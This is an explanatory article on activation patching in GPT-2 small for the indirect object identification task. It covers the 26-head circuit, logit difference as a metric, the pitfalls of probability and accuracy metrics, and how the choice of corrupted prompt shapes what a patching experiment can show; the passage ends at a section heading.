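# Logit Difference and Corrupted Prompts in Activation Patching on Indirect Object Identification

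## The task, the model and the three runs of a patching experiment

Activation patching is a method of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by how its internal parts work. An experimenter runs a language model on one text, saves the intermediate numbers it computes (its activations), and copies some of them into a run on a second text. If the answer changes, the copied activations probably carry something that the answer depends on. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation among the method's other names.

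A standard exercise in activation patching uses GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", the model continues with "Mary". The exercise is to find which parts of the model make "Mary" more likely than "John". Learners can check their results against *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which explains in detail how GPT-2 small completes such sentences.

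### The sentence and its labels

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence with the name that has appeared once rather than the name that has appeared twice. The opening clause introduces two people, and the main clause mentions one of them again, as the giver of something. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 English first names, with the two names in either order. GPT-2 small performed the task reliably, scoring the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

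Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The shops sentence comes from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook that splits it into 15 tokens, counting a start-of-text marker at position 0. (GPT-2's training did not use the marker in this way, but adding it often makes the model's behaviour steadier.) Four positions have labels:

- **S1** is the first mention of the subject's name: "John", at position 2.
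- **IO** is the indirect object's name: "Mary", at position 4.
- **S2** is the second mention of the subject's name: "John" again, at position 10.
- **END** is the last token: "to", at position 14, where the model makes its prediction.

The token just after S1, here "and" at position 3, also matters, and Wang and colleagues call it S1+1. The notebook uses only single-token names and prompts of the same length, so position 10 in one prompt lines up with position 10 in another. Patching requires this alignment because it copies activations between matching positions.

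A person could solve the task by listing the names so far, crossing out any that occurs twice, and saying the one that is left. Crossing out the repeated name is harder for a language model than it looks. At END the model can attend to earlier names, but attention counts them poorly. Neel Nanda, the notebook's author, points out that an attention weight of 0.3 on each of two Johns brings back the same thing as a weight of 0.6 on a single John. The problem is much easier at S2, where the model only has to check whether the current token has occurred before. A natural design is therefore to detect the repetition at S2 and then move that information to END. GPT-2 small does work roughly that way, though Nanda acknowledges that he already knew the published answer when he set out this reasoning.

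### The parts of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which makes 144 in all, followed by one MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer.

At every token position the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream. It starts as the sum of two vectors, one for the token's identity and one for its position in the text. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds its own output to it:

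*stream after the layer = stream before the layer + outputs of the 12 heads + output of the MLP*

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a later layer can cancel an earlier output only by adding a vector that offsets it. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can replace one term, such as the output of a single head, while leaving the other terms alone.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a *query* vector from the stream and compares it with *key* vectors from that position and every earlier one, which gives a set of weights that add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to sum the *value* vectors from the same positions, and adds the result to the stream at the query's position. "Head 9.9 attends from END to IO" means that at position 14, head 9 of layer 9 (both numbers count from zero) puts most of its weight on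 "Mary".

Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads because MLP layers work on one position at a time, so they cannot move information about the repeated name from S2 to END. They also found that the MLPs matter, since the model favoured the wrong name when they disabled every MLP after the first. They left the details to later work.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream at END and converts it into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities. The usual measure of success on IOI is the logit difference, which is the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the S name.

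### The heads that do the work

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking first for the heads that affect them directly, then for the heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. They mainly used path patching, a narrower form of activation patching in which the replaced activation can influence only one chosen later component. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

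| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | Leaves a record at S1+1 of which name came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | Gives the same signal, using the previous token heads' record |
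| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Steers the name movers' attention away from S1 and S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | Copies the name it attends to and so raises that name's logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Varies | Takes over the copying if the name movers stop working |

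Twenty-six heads are 18% of the model's 144, but each does its part at one position only, and counted as pairs of head and position the circuit is 1.1% of the model. (The abstract of the conference version of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 heads. The list of heads by class in the 2022 text has 26.)

In the shops sentence, the first relevant step happens at "and", where heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token, "John", and write information about that name at position 3.

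The second "John" is at position 10. Duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John" at position 2, while induction heads attend to position 3 because the record there matches the current token. Induction heads are a known type of head that normally continues repeated text by predicting whatever followed the last time. Here, the rest of the circuit uses their output as a sign that "John" is a repeat and as a pointer to its first position. Wang and colleagues did not establish how this works inside the heads.

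S-inhibition heads move this information to position 14 (END). On average, they give 0.51 of their attention at END to S2, and what they copy from there goes into the queries of the name movers. They copy both a token signal, which indicates the name to avoid, and a position signal, which indicates the position to avoid. The position signal has the larger effect.

The name movers could otherwise attend to either name. With both Johns suppressed, they attend mainly to "Mary" at position 4 and copy it into the residual stream at END, which raises the logit for "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured an average attention of 0.59 from these heads to IO, and Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured 0.58 on 500 sentences of their own. The two negative name movers somewhat reduce the model's confidence in "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculate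 that this reduces the loss when the model is wrong.

The evidence in the table is strongest for the three name movers. For each, the name at the input was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have less distinct attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" members of their classes. The backup name movers are the eight otherwise unclassified heads whose effect passed a 2% threshold once the name movers were disabled, and only four of them closely resemble name movers. The circuit as a whole works fairly well on its own, since disabling every head outside it reduced the average logit difference by only 13%.

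### Clean, corrupted and patched

A patching experiment needs a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted version of it, in which the information behind the behaviour is missing or different. For the shops sentence, the smallest useful alteration replaces S2 with the other name, giving "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to". The right answer is now "John". Other ways of corrupting the sentence give different results, but this one is enough to show the procedure, which Zhang and Nanda describe as three runs.

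1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. **Patched run.** Run the model on the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen activation, overwrite it with the value saved from the clean run, and let everything after that point proceed as usual.

Suppose the chosen activation is the output of head 8.6 at END. In the corrupted run, this S-inhibition head steers the name movers away from Mary, because Mary is the repeated name. The patch replaces that output with the head's output from the clean run, which steers them away from John. The name movers are in layers 9 and 10, so they compute their attention from the altered stream, and some of it should shift from "John" to "Mary". The shift will be partial because the other three S-inhibition heads still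 carry the corrupted signal. If the logit difference moves towards its clean value, head 8.6 carries some of the information that separates the two prompts.

The first two runs are done only once per pair of prompts. Each activation tested then requires one more run, so testing every head takes 144 more. The activation can also be larger or smaller than a head's output. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a range from the whole residual stream at one position down to a single neuron. An experimenter can also copy an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one instead, which tests something different.

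### Why two similar prompts

An older and simpler test is to delete a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and see whether the behaviour survives. But a component rarely does only one thing. Most of the name movers also help GPT-2 small continue repeated strings of random tokens, a task unrelated to indirect objects. Deleting head 9.9 removes all of its functions at once. Zero is also an arbitrary value, as Wang and colleagues observe, because later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant. They found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results, so they replaced activations with their averages instead.

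Replacing a component's output with an average disrupts the model less, but it still doesn't show what the component was for. For example, when Wang and colleagues disabled the first MLP layer in this way, the logit difference changed sign, meaning the model preferred the wrong name. This is weak evidence that the layer is central to IOI, because Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP strongly affects GPT-2's output whatever the task.

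Patching between two similar prompts avoids most of this. Overwriting a corrupted activation with a clean one amounts to adding the difference between them:

*patched activation = corrupted activation + (clean activation − corrupted activation)*

Whatever the two activations have in common cancels in the bracket. Nanda's *How to Think About Activation Patching* describes the model as a large collection of circuits, many of them active on any given sentence. One may detect that the text is in English, and another that a capital letter should follow a full stop. Nearly all of them behave the same whether John or Mary is the repeated name, so a patch leaves them unchanged and alters mostly the information about which name is repeated.

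The choice of the second prompt therefore determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the same sentence locates the parts that detect the language.

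With this control, the experiment cannot detect what makes GPT-2 small predict a name at the end of the shops sentence, rather than "the" or "them", because both versions call for a name and that part of the computation is common to the two runs. The experiment shows only how the model picks between the two names once it is going to produce one of them.

### Where the exercise comes from

The shops sentence is the first of eight prompts in the demo notebook for TransformerLens, a software library for reading and altering the activations of models like GPT-2. The notebook has four sentence frames, each in two versions that differ in which of the two names is repeated, so every prompt has a partner to patch from. Nanda prioritises speed in the notebook, writing that he will "skimp on rigour" and look for suggestive evidence of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already established.

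Many learners meet the exercise through ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in machine-learning engineering for AI safety. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, its IOI exercises began as Nanda's notebook, and the rest came from replicating the paper directly. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* lists them as set 1.4.1 in the current curriculum. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) refer readers to chapter 1.3 for activation patching, but ARENA has since reorganised its interpretability material.

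The set begins with the task and the setup. It then covers logit attribution, which splits the final logits into each component's direct contribution, followed by activation patching. The path patching section starts with the simplest case, from one component directly to the final value of the residual stream, because the other variants had become complicated to code. The set ends with a full replication of the circuit.

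## Logit difference as the measure of success

A run of GPT-2 small ends with a logit for each of about 50,000 tokens, and a patching experiment may compare hundreds of runs. The experimenter therefore needs one number per run. On IOI the usual choice is the logit difference at END:

*logit difference = logit(IO) − logit(S)*

Both names come from the clean prompt. For the shops sentence, the measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in all three runs, even though "John" is the right answer to the corrupted sentence. A positive value means the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, a November 2026 paper on learned interventions, it is standard practice to use this measure rescaled to show how much of the clean value a patch recovers.

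### Why a difference of logits

A single logit means little on its own. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates every logit and divides by the total, so the log-probability of a token is

*log p(token) = logit(token) − log(sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary)*

The second term is the same for every token. Adding 5 to all the logits adds 5 to that term as well, and no probability changes. In the difference between two tokens the term disappears:

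*log p(Mary) − log p(John) = logit(Mary) − logit(John)*

The logit difference is therefore also the difference of log-probabilities, and its exponential is the odds of Mary against John.

An example in the TransformerLens notebook shows this. Given the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ...", GPT-2 small assigns "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, and "John" a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.54%. The logits differ by 2.74, and the exponential of 2.74 is about 15.5, which matches the ratio of the two probabilities up to rounding.

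Other words compete for the same slot. In this example, "the" has a probability of 4.67% and "them" 4.11%, so both are about as likely as "John". The logit difference excludes these other words. Zhang and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary attention head that raises the logits of all names equally. If a patch disturbed this head, the probability and logit of "Mary" would change, but the difference between the two names' logits would not.

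### Four sentences, each with both answers

The notebook's eight prompts use four sentences, each appearing once with the first-mentioned name as the answer and once with the second. The shops sentence has a logit difference of 3.337 when the answer is "Mary" and 3.202 when it is "John".

| Names, in order of first mention | First name is the answer | Second name is the answer | Mean of the pair | Half the gap |
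|---|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary | 3.202 | 3.337 | 3.27 | 0.07 |
| Tom, James | 2.709 | 3.797 | 3.25 | 0.54 |
| Dan, Sid | 1.720 | 5.281 | 3.50 | 1.78 |
| Martin, Amy | 2.601 | 5.767 | 4.18 | 1.58 |

The mean logit difference across all eight prompts is 3.552, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. (The notebook rounds to 3.5 before exponentiating and gets 33.) Because this is a mean of log odds, 35 is the geometric mean of the eight odds. The odds range from under 6 to 1 for "Dan" to about 320 to 1 for "Amy". Their ordinary average is 81, most of which comes from two prompts.

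Averaging the logit difference over each pair of prompts cancels the model's bias towards either name. A language model assigns some names higher probability than others regardless of the sentence, because some names are more common in its training text. Suppose the model favours one name by *b* logits, and detecting which name is repeated adds *s* logits to the correct name's lead. The logit difference is then *s + b* when the favoured name is the answer and *s − b* when the other one is. The average of the two is *s*, and half the gap between them is *b*.

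One source of such a lean is the bias in GPT-2 small's last normalisation step, a fixed vector that the model adds whatever the input. It raises "John" by about 1 logit relative to "Mary". An experimenter who used only the prompt whose answer is "Mary" would therefore start about one logit too low from this source alone. (Other parts of the model must push the other way, since the John and Mary pair has almost no gap overall.)

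The Dan and Sid pair shows how much the averaging matters. One of its prompts, taken alone, suggests that the model can barely do the task, and the other suggests that it does the task very well, but their mean of 3.50 is close to the means of the first two pairs. In all four pairs, the logit difference is also larger when the second-mentioned name is the answer. The model could be favoring those particular names or the more recent name, and these eight prompts can't separate the two explanations because swapping the answer changes both the name and its position. Averaging cancels either preference if it is equally strong in both versions of the sentence.

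### How well the model does the task

In the same test where the IO name scored above the S name 99.3% of the time, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, almost the same as on the notebook's eight prompts. The mean probability of the IO name was only 49%, and Zhang and Nanda found 48% on 500 sentences. The IO name can score above the S name almost every time with a probability this low because much of the remaining probability goes to other words, such as "the" and "them".

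In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, published in May, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) report a lower figure for GPT-2 small, 79.7% accuracy on 300 IOI prompts. They describe this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the two papers count different things. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had the model generate three tokens, choosing the likeliest each time, and counted a success only if the first word was exactly the IO name. The name therefore had to be likelier than every other token in the vocabulary, not just likelier than S. A model that gives Mary 35 times the probability of John would fail this test if it gave "the" a slightly higher probability than Mary, though it would pass a test that compared only IO with S.

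The failures were also concentrated in one kind of prompt. When the gift was "the keys", one of eight possible gifts, the model failed on 42 of 45 prompts. It failed on only 19 of the other 255 (92.5% accuracy). The headline accuracy of 79.7% is the lowest from five random samples of prompts, and the highest was 85.7%. One possible explanation for the keys result is that "the keys to" often continues with "the house" or "the car". If so, the model may score the correct name above the other name and still fail. The logit difference on those 45 prompts would show whether it does.

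### A direction in the residual stream

The logit difference has another advantage, which comes from how the model computes its logits. After the last layer, GPT-2 small takes the residual stream at END, subtracts its mean, divides by its standard deviation σ, and multiplies the result by a matrix called the unembedding. This matrix holds one vector of 768 numbers for each token. (The normalisation also has learned weights and biases, which TransformerLens merges into the unembedding.) A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the normalised stream, plus a constant. Let *d* be the vector for "Mary" minus the vector for "John", and *x* the stream at END with its mean already removed. Then

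*logit difference = (x · d) / σ + constant*

So the metric measures how far the stream points along one fixed direction. Because the stream is a sum, the dot product is one too:

*logit difference = (c₁ · d) / σ + (c₂ · d) / σ + … + constant*

Here *c₁*, *c₂* and so on are the vectors that make up the stream, such as the output of a single head. Each term is the amount that one component adds directly to the preference for Mary. Computing these terms is called direct logit attribution. To check the formula, the notebook projects the final stream of each of the eight prompts onto its own direction, and the average is again 3.552. It can leave out the constant, which changes sign between the two versions of each sentence and so cancels in the average.

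Direct logit attribution gives a figure for every head from a single run, without a corrupted prompt or patching. Applying it to the residual stream after each layer (a variant known as the logit lens) shows that the model has almost no preference for the right name until layer 7. Nearly all of the preference comes from the attention heads of layer 9, and it shrinks afterwards. The MLPs contribute little directly. Among single heads, 9.6 and 9.9 add the most to the logit difference, while 10.7 and 11.10 subtract the most. Head 10.7 alone lowers it by about 1.9, which shifts the odds about sevenfold towards the wrong name. These four heads are two of the name movers and both negative name movers, so the method identifies much of the end of the circuit in minutes.

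Direct logit attribution can't detect the rest of the circuit. S-inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend, and duplicate token heads write at S2, so neither has to write anything along *d* at END. Activation patching also counts a component's effects through later components, which is the main reason to use it next.

#### How far to trust the attributions

The split into terms is exact only if σ stays at its value from the actual run. But σ depends on the whole stream, so removing a component would change σ and rescale everything else. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting discrepancy in GPT-2 small. For each head, they compared the attributed contribution with the change in the logit after subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. Over 1,000 passages of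 ordinary text, the two differed by 49% of the average effect. In a version of the model they had retrained to work without the normalisation, the discrepancy was zero.

The error of half the effect arose when Baroni and colleagues attributed the logit of a single correct token. The error from a changed σ is proportional to the total that the rest of the stream contributes to whatever is being attributed. In the store sentence, that total would be about 18 for the logit of "Mary" and under 3 for the logit difference, so attributions of the logit difference on IOI probably have a smaller error, at least in absolute terms.

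There is also some evidence that the ranking of components is preserved. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), which studies how GPT-2 small completes date ranges, checked its attributions for neurons in MLP 10 against path patching along the neurons' direct routes to the output. The results were essentially the same except in magnitude. Wang and colleagues left out the final normalisation when they projected head outputs onto name directions, because they had found that approximating it was complicated and gave similar correlations.

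Another problem arises when a later component erases what an earlier one wrote. Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model, where six heads in layer 2 together removed about 90% of what head 0.2 had written to the residual stream. Head 0.2 still received sizeable attributions on four prompts that the researchers chose to produce them, such as one where the model must choose between "bottom" and "top". These attributions hardly changed when the head was given unrelated text, so it can't have been using the prompt to pick the answer. The heads that removed its output received attributions of roughly the opposite sign. On IOI, a surprisingly large attribution to an early head carries the greatest risk of being misleading. The risk is lower for heads 9.6 and 9.9, because only two layers follow theirs and much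 other evidence supports their role.

### What goes wrong with other metrics

An attention head adds a vector to the residual stream, which changes the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that this makes logits the natural unit for a transformer. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 raises the logit difference by 1 wherever it acts, but its apparent importance when measured by probability depends on what the other components are doing.

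The table below shows the size of the problem. For three starting probabilities of the IO name, it gives the effect of raising or lowering the IO logit by 2 while every other logit stays fixed. The starting probabilities come from measurements by Zhang and Nanda and by Wang and colleagues. The swapped prompt is corrupted by replacing S2 with the IO name, and the ABC prompt has three unrelated names in the three slots.

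| Run | IO probability at the start | After +2 | After −2 | Change in log-probability from +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC prompt | 0.05% | 0.37% | 0.007% | 2.00 |
| Swapped prompt | 3% | 18.6% | 0.42% | 1.82 |
| Clean prompt | 49% | 87.7% | 11.5% | 0.58 |

The logit difference changes by 2 in every row, but the probability rises by a third of a percentage point in the first row and by 39 points in the last. A heatmap of probabilities will therefore exaggerate changes near the middle of the range and understate the rest.

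**Log-probability** works better at low probabilities, but it saturates at high ones, because the log-probability of an already likely token can't rise much further. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several metrics for GPT-2 medium completing a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower. The log-probability of the right city levels off after layer 17, although the logit difference shows that the model's confidence can still grow. The log-probability of "Mary" can also rise for reasons unrelated to which person is the recipient, such as a patch raising the logits of all names or lowering those of "the" and "them".

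Wang and colleagues' variants of the task show this. When they inserted a sentence that brought the mentions of the subject (S) to three, the mean IO probability rose from 49% to 59%, but the logit difference rose only from 3.55 to 3.64. Most of the gain in probability must therefore have come from words other than the S name. When the inserted sentence mentioned the IO name instead, as in "Mary had a good day", the logit difference fell by about two-thirds, to 1.23, while the IO probability fell by only about a quarter, to 36%.

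**Accuracy** changes only when a patch moves a prompt's logit difference across zero. On the notebook's swapped prompts the average logit difference is −3.55, so a patch has to add more than 3.55 before a typical prompt flips to the other name. Patching a head that adds 1.5 would leave accuracy on that prompt unchanged. If several heads each contribute part of the answer, patching them may not change accuracy at all, or may change it only for the head that moves the logit difference past zero. Accuracy is more useful at the end of an investigation, for checking whether a proposed circuit gets the answer right.

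**The raw IO logit** avoids both saturation and thresholds, but its baseline is arbitrary, so a component that raises every logit equally appears to help. Shifting the logits to have a mean of zero, as TransformerLens does by default, removes this error, but a head that raises the logits of all names would still look important.

**KL divergence** (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another over the whole vocabulary. Zhang and Nanda measured it from the clean run's output and counted a patch as helpful if it brought the corrupted run's output closer to the clean one. With swapped prompts, it identified the same heads as the logit difference, and they consider it a reasonable choice. It is less specific than the logit difference because it also counts changes unrelated to the two names, such as a shift in probability from "the" to "them".

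The run from which divergence is measured also matters. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how added vectors make models refuse requests, points out that distance from the corrupted output alone can give a high score to a patch that moves the output away from both the corrupted and the clean outputs. The study therefore subtracted the distance to the clean output from this measure. The results were so close to those from the logit difference that the study kept the logit difference as its main metric.

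### How probability hides a negative head

Zhang and Nanda found head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, using either logit difference or KL divergence, but not using probability.

They patched each head's clean output into runs on swapped prompts, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. In the clean run of the shops sentence, head 11.10 lowers the logit of "Mary", but in the corrupted run it should lower the logit of "John" instead, because the names have swapped roles. Patching in the clean output therefore lowers the logit of "Mary" and raises that of "John". The logit difference includes both changes. The probability of "Mary" depends much less on the change to "John", and it is already very small before patching.

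In the corrupted runs the mean probability of the IO name was 0.03. A probability can't go below zero, so no patch could have an effect lower than −0.03. The mean effect across heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, which puts the threshold for a negative head at

*0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027*

A head that lowers the probability of the IO name could be detected only if its effect fell between −0.027 and −0.03, which means cutting the average probability from 0.03 to 0.003 or less. Head 11.10, with an effect of −0.022, cut the probability by nearly three-quarters, to about 0.008, but its effect was only 1.7 standard deviations below the mean, so it was not detected. Head 10.7, the stronger of the two negative name movers, did fall within that range.

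If the floor causes the probability metric to miss negative heads, the metric should detect them when the IO name starts with a higher probability. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted S2 by adding random noise to its embedding, the IO name still had a probability of 0.13, and the metric detected both negative heads.

The ABC prompt, by contrast, contains none of the original names, and the IO name's probability drops to 0.0005. Patching can then lower it by at most 0.0005, which would be invisible on any heatmap that also shows the positive heads. In this setting, probability detected neither negative name mover, while logit difference still detected both. Zhang and Nanda recommend against using probability for this reason. On any task, if the corruption makes the right answer very unlikely, its probability can't fall far enough to reveal a harmful component.

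### When damage looks like recovery

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference also has a weakness. It can rise because the correct name's logit went up or because the wrong name's logit went down. On a swapped prompt, the corrupted run gives the wrong name a high logit, which can then fall a long way. A patch that disrupts the model will tend to lower that logit, and so raise the difference, even if the patch carries no information about who gave the bag to whom.

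Suppose a corrupted run gives "John" a probability of 70% and "Mary" 4.5%, the reverse of the store sentence. The logit difference is −2.74. One patch brings both names to 37%. Another leaves "Mary" at 4.5% and lowers "John" to 4.5%, with the lost probability spread over unrelated words. Both patches give a logit difference of 0, as would a broken model that assigned every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The notebook's average logit difference is 3.55 on clean prompts and −3.55 on swapped ones, so a score of 0 there would count as halfway to full recovery.

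The remedy is to measure each name's change from the corrupted run separately. Log-probabilities are safest for this, because a raw logit can shift along with all the others. In the example, the log-probability of "Mary" rises by 2.1 under the first patch and doesn't change under the second.

- **IO up and S down** is the pattern to expect from a patch that redirects the name movers from one person to the other.
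- **S down with IO flat or falling** is a warning. It does not prove damage, since a patch could stop a head from copying "John" without making it copy "Mary". A look at the likeliest tokens helps here: if sensible alternatives such as "the" and "them" have given way to unrelated words, the patch has probably broken something.

With an ABC prompt the danger is smaller, because "John" is not in the text and has no inflated logit to lose.

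Once the model has produced its logits, the experimenter can compute several metrics from them without further runs. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest keeping a table with one row per patch and one column per metric. They trust the logit difference most when the metrics give different results.

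## Designing the corrupted prompt

Patching can reveal only what differs between the two prompts, because it leaves unchanged whatever their activations share. In GPT-2 small, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so every activation before the first altered token is identical in the two runs. The swapped prompt, which has "Mary" in place of the second "John", first differs from the clean one at position 10. Patching any activation at positions 0 to 9, in any layer, therefore does not change the logit difference. Wang and colleagues include the previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, in the circuit. These heads contribute to the task at position 3, so an experiment that used only swapped prompts could not show that they matter there.

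Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted input largely defines the task under study. For example, if the corruption replaces a name with a random one, the experiment is about choosing the indirect object over a random name, which is not the same as producing the indirect object.

One of their results fits this view. They searched GPT-2 small for the connections that matter on IOI, using a fast approximation to patching, and tested the resulting circuits by replacing everything outside them with activations from corrupted prompts. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the full model and random circuits score 0.75, the circuits found with corrupted-prompt activations scored 0.03, while those found with average activations scored 0.29, probably because that search was less like the test.

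### Seven ways to corrupt one sentence

The table shows seven corruptions of the shops sentence. "Identity" means which name is repeated, and "position" means where that name first appears.

| Corruption | Names at positions 2, 4 and 10 | Identity of the repeated name | Position of its first mention | Does any name repeat? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | John, Mary, John | John | 2 | Yes | Mary |
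| Swapped S2 | John, Mary, Mary | Changes to Mary | Changes to 4 | Yes | Changes to John |
| IO and S1 exchanged | Mary, John, John | Same | Changes to 4 | Yes | Same |
| Names exchanged throughout | Mary, John, Mary | Changes to Mary | Same | Yes | Changes to John |
| New names, repetition kept | Alice, Bob, Alice | Changes to Alice | Same | Yes | Changes to Bob |
| Third name at S2 | John, Mary, Alice | None | None | No | John or Mary |
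| New names at S1 and IO | Alice, Bob, John | None | None | No | Alice or Bob |
| ABC | Alice, Bob, Carol | None | None | No | Alice or Bob |

**Swapping S2** is the usual starting point. It alters one token, keeps both names in the text and turns the right answer into the wrong one, so it is useful for tracing information about the repeated name from position 10 to position 14. Its main weakness is that identity and position change together. If a head's output matters, the experiment can't show whether the head carries "John" or "the name at position 2".

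Nanda also points out that the experiment shows where the information about S2 goes, but not what the model computes from it. GPT-2 small detects the repetition at S2 and moves the result to END. A different model might instead copy the name "John" from S2 to END and rule out any matching earlier name there. Patching the residual stream with swapped prompts could give similar results for both models.

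**Exchanging IO and S1** separates position from identity, because John is still the repeated name but now first appears at position 4. The right answer is still "Mary", so the clean and corrupted runs have similar logit differences and a patch can recover little. This prompt is more useful as a source of activations to patch into a few chosen heads. Those heads then carry position information that conflicts with the rest of the run, and the experimenter can measure how much the conflict lowers the logit difference.

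**Exchanging the names throughout** does the reverse, changing which name repeats but not where the repetition occurs. Heimersheim and Nanda include this example in their table of IOI corruptions, but they label it as moving the names without changing the subject, when the subject changes from John to Mary. They say it traces the value of the indirect object but not its position, which is consistent with the example but not with the label.

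**New names with the repetition kept** also hold position fixed. The identity information is then unrelated to that in the clean prompt rather than opposite to it, which matters in the experiment on S-inhibition heads below. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest replacing one or more names this way to find where the model represents the names themselves.

**Replacing S2 with a third name** removes the repetition but keeps John and Mary in their original positions. This tests whether a component responds to the presence of a repeated name. With Alice as the giver, either John or Mary could receive the bag, so the model has no basis for preferring one of them other than its existing bias.

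**Replacing the names at S1 and IO** leaves the John at position 10 as the only original name. Zhang and Nanda used this corruption to highlight where the model processes the values of the two earlier names. It brings out the name movers, which copy one of those values to END. Replacing S1 also removes the repetition, so this corruption doesn't test the effect of name values alone.

**ABC prompts** remove all of this at once because they contain three unrelated names, none of them repeated. Wang and colleagues disabled a component by replacing its output with its average over ABC prompts. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that one name occurs twice. They averaged within each template so that the replacement still carried the right grammatical information for its position.

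### Exploring with narrow changes, confirming with wide ones

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for exploring, which means patching components one at a time to see which matter, and large changes for confirming. Small changes help with exploring because a head with a large effect must be related to the one property that differs between the prompts. The experimenter would learn much less about what the head does if five properties differed.

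Narrow changes also make the scores easier to interpret in both directions of patching. Denoising, which copies clean activations into a corrupted run, tends to miss components because restoring one may not be enough when the corruption has disrupted many others. Noising, which copies corrupted activations into a clean run, tends to flag too many components because removing any of several necessary ones can break the behaviour. A narrow change reduces both errors, since restoring one component recovers more of the behaviour and replacing one disrupts less of it.

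To confirm a proposed circuit, the experimenter noises every component outside it and checks that the model still does the task. The corrupted prompts for this test must vary every property that the circuit is supposed to handle.

Suppose someone proposes a circuit that omits the previous token heads and tests it with swapped prompts. At position 3 the corrupted activations equal the clean ones, so replacing the outputs of heads 2.2 and 4.11 there changes nothing. Both heads still supply the induction heads, and the test can't reveal the omission. With ABC prompts, position 2 holds a different name, so the information these heads write at position 3 changes and the induction heads lose what they were matching against. The omission may then show up as a lower logit difference.

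Wide changes to the prompt can make noising and denoising disagree about which heads matter most. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small by their effect under noising and again under denoising. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order, was 0.919 with a corruption that swapped the name tokens but 0.509 with ABC prompts. In GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, the correlation fell as low as 0.15.

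They also proved a bound that explains the pattern. For a single head, and provided the later layers compute a smooth function,

*|noising effect − denoising effect| ≤ (change in the head) × (change in everything that bypasses it) × (curvature of the later layers)*

The two changes are how far the head's output moves when the prompt changes and how far the signals running alongside it move. "Curvature" measures how far the later layers depart from a linear response. Similar prompts keep both changes small, so a head has about the same effect whether the rest of the model is in its clean or its corrupted state. With an ABC prompt, both changes are larger, and a head's score depends more on the state of the rest of the model.

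So no row of the table is best for the whole investigation. The advice in TransformerLens is to try several corrupted prompts, work out beforehand what each can and can't show, and compare the results. For example, if a head matters when S2 is swapped but not when the names are exchanged throughout, it probably carries information about position.

### The position signal and the token signal

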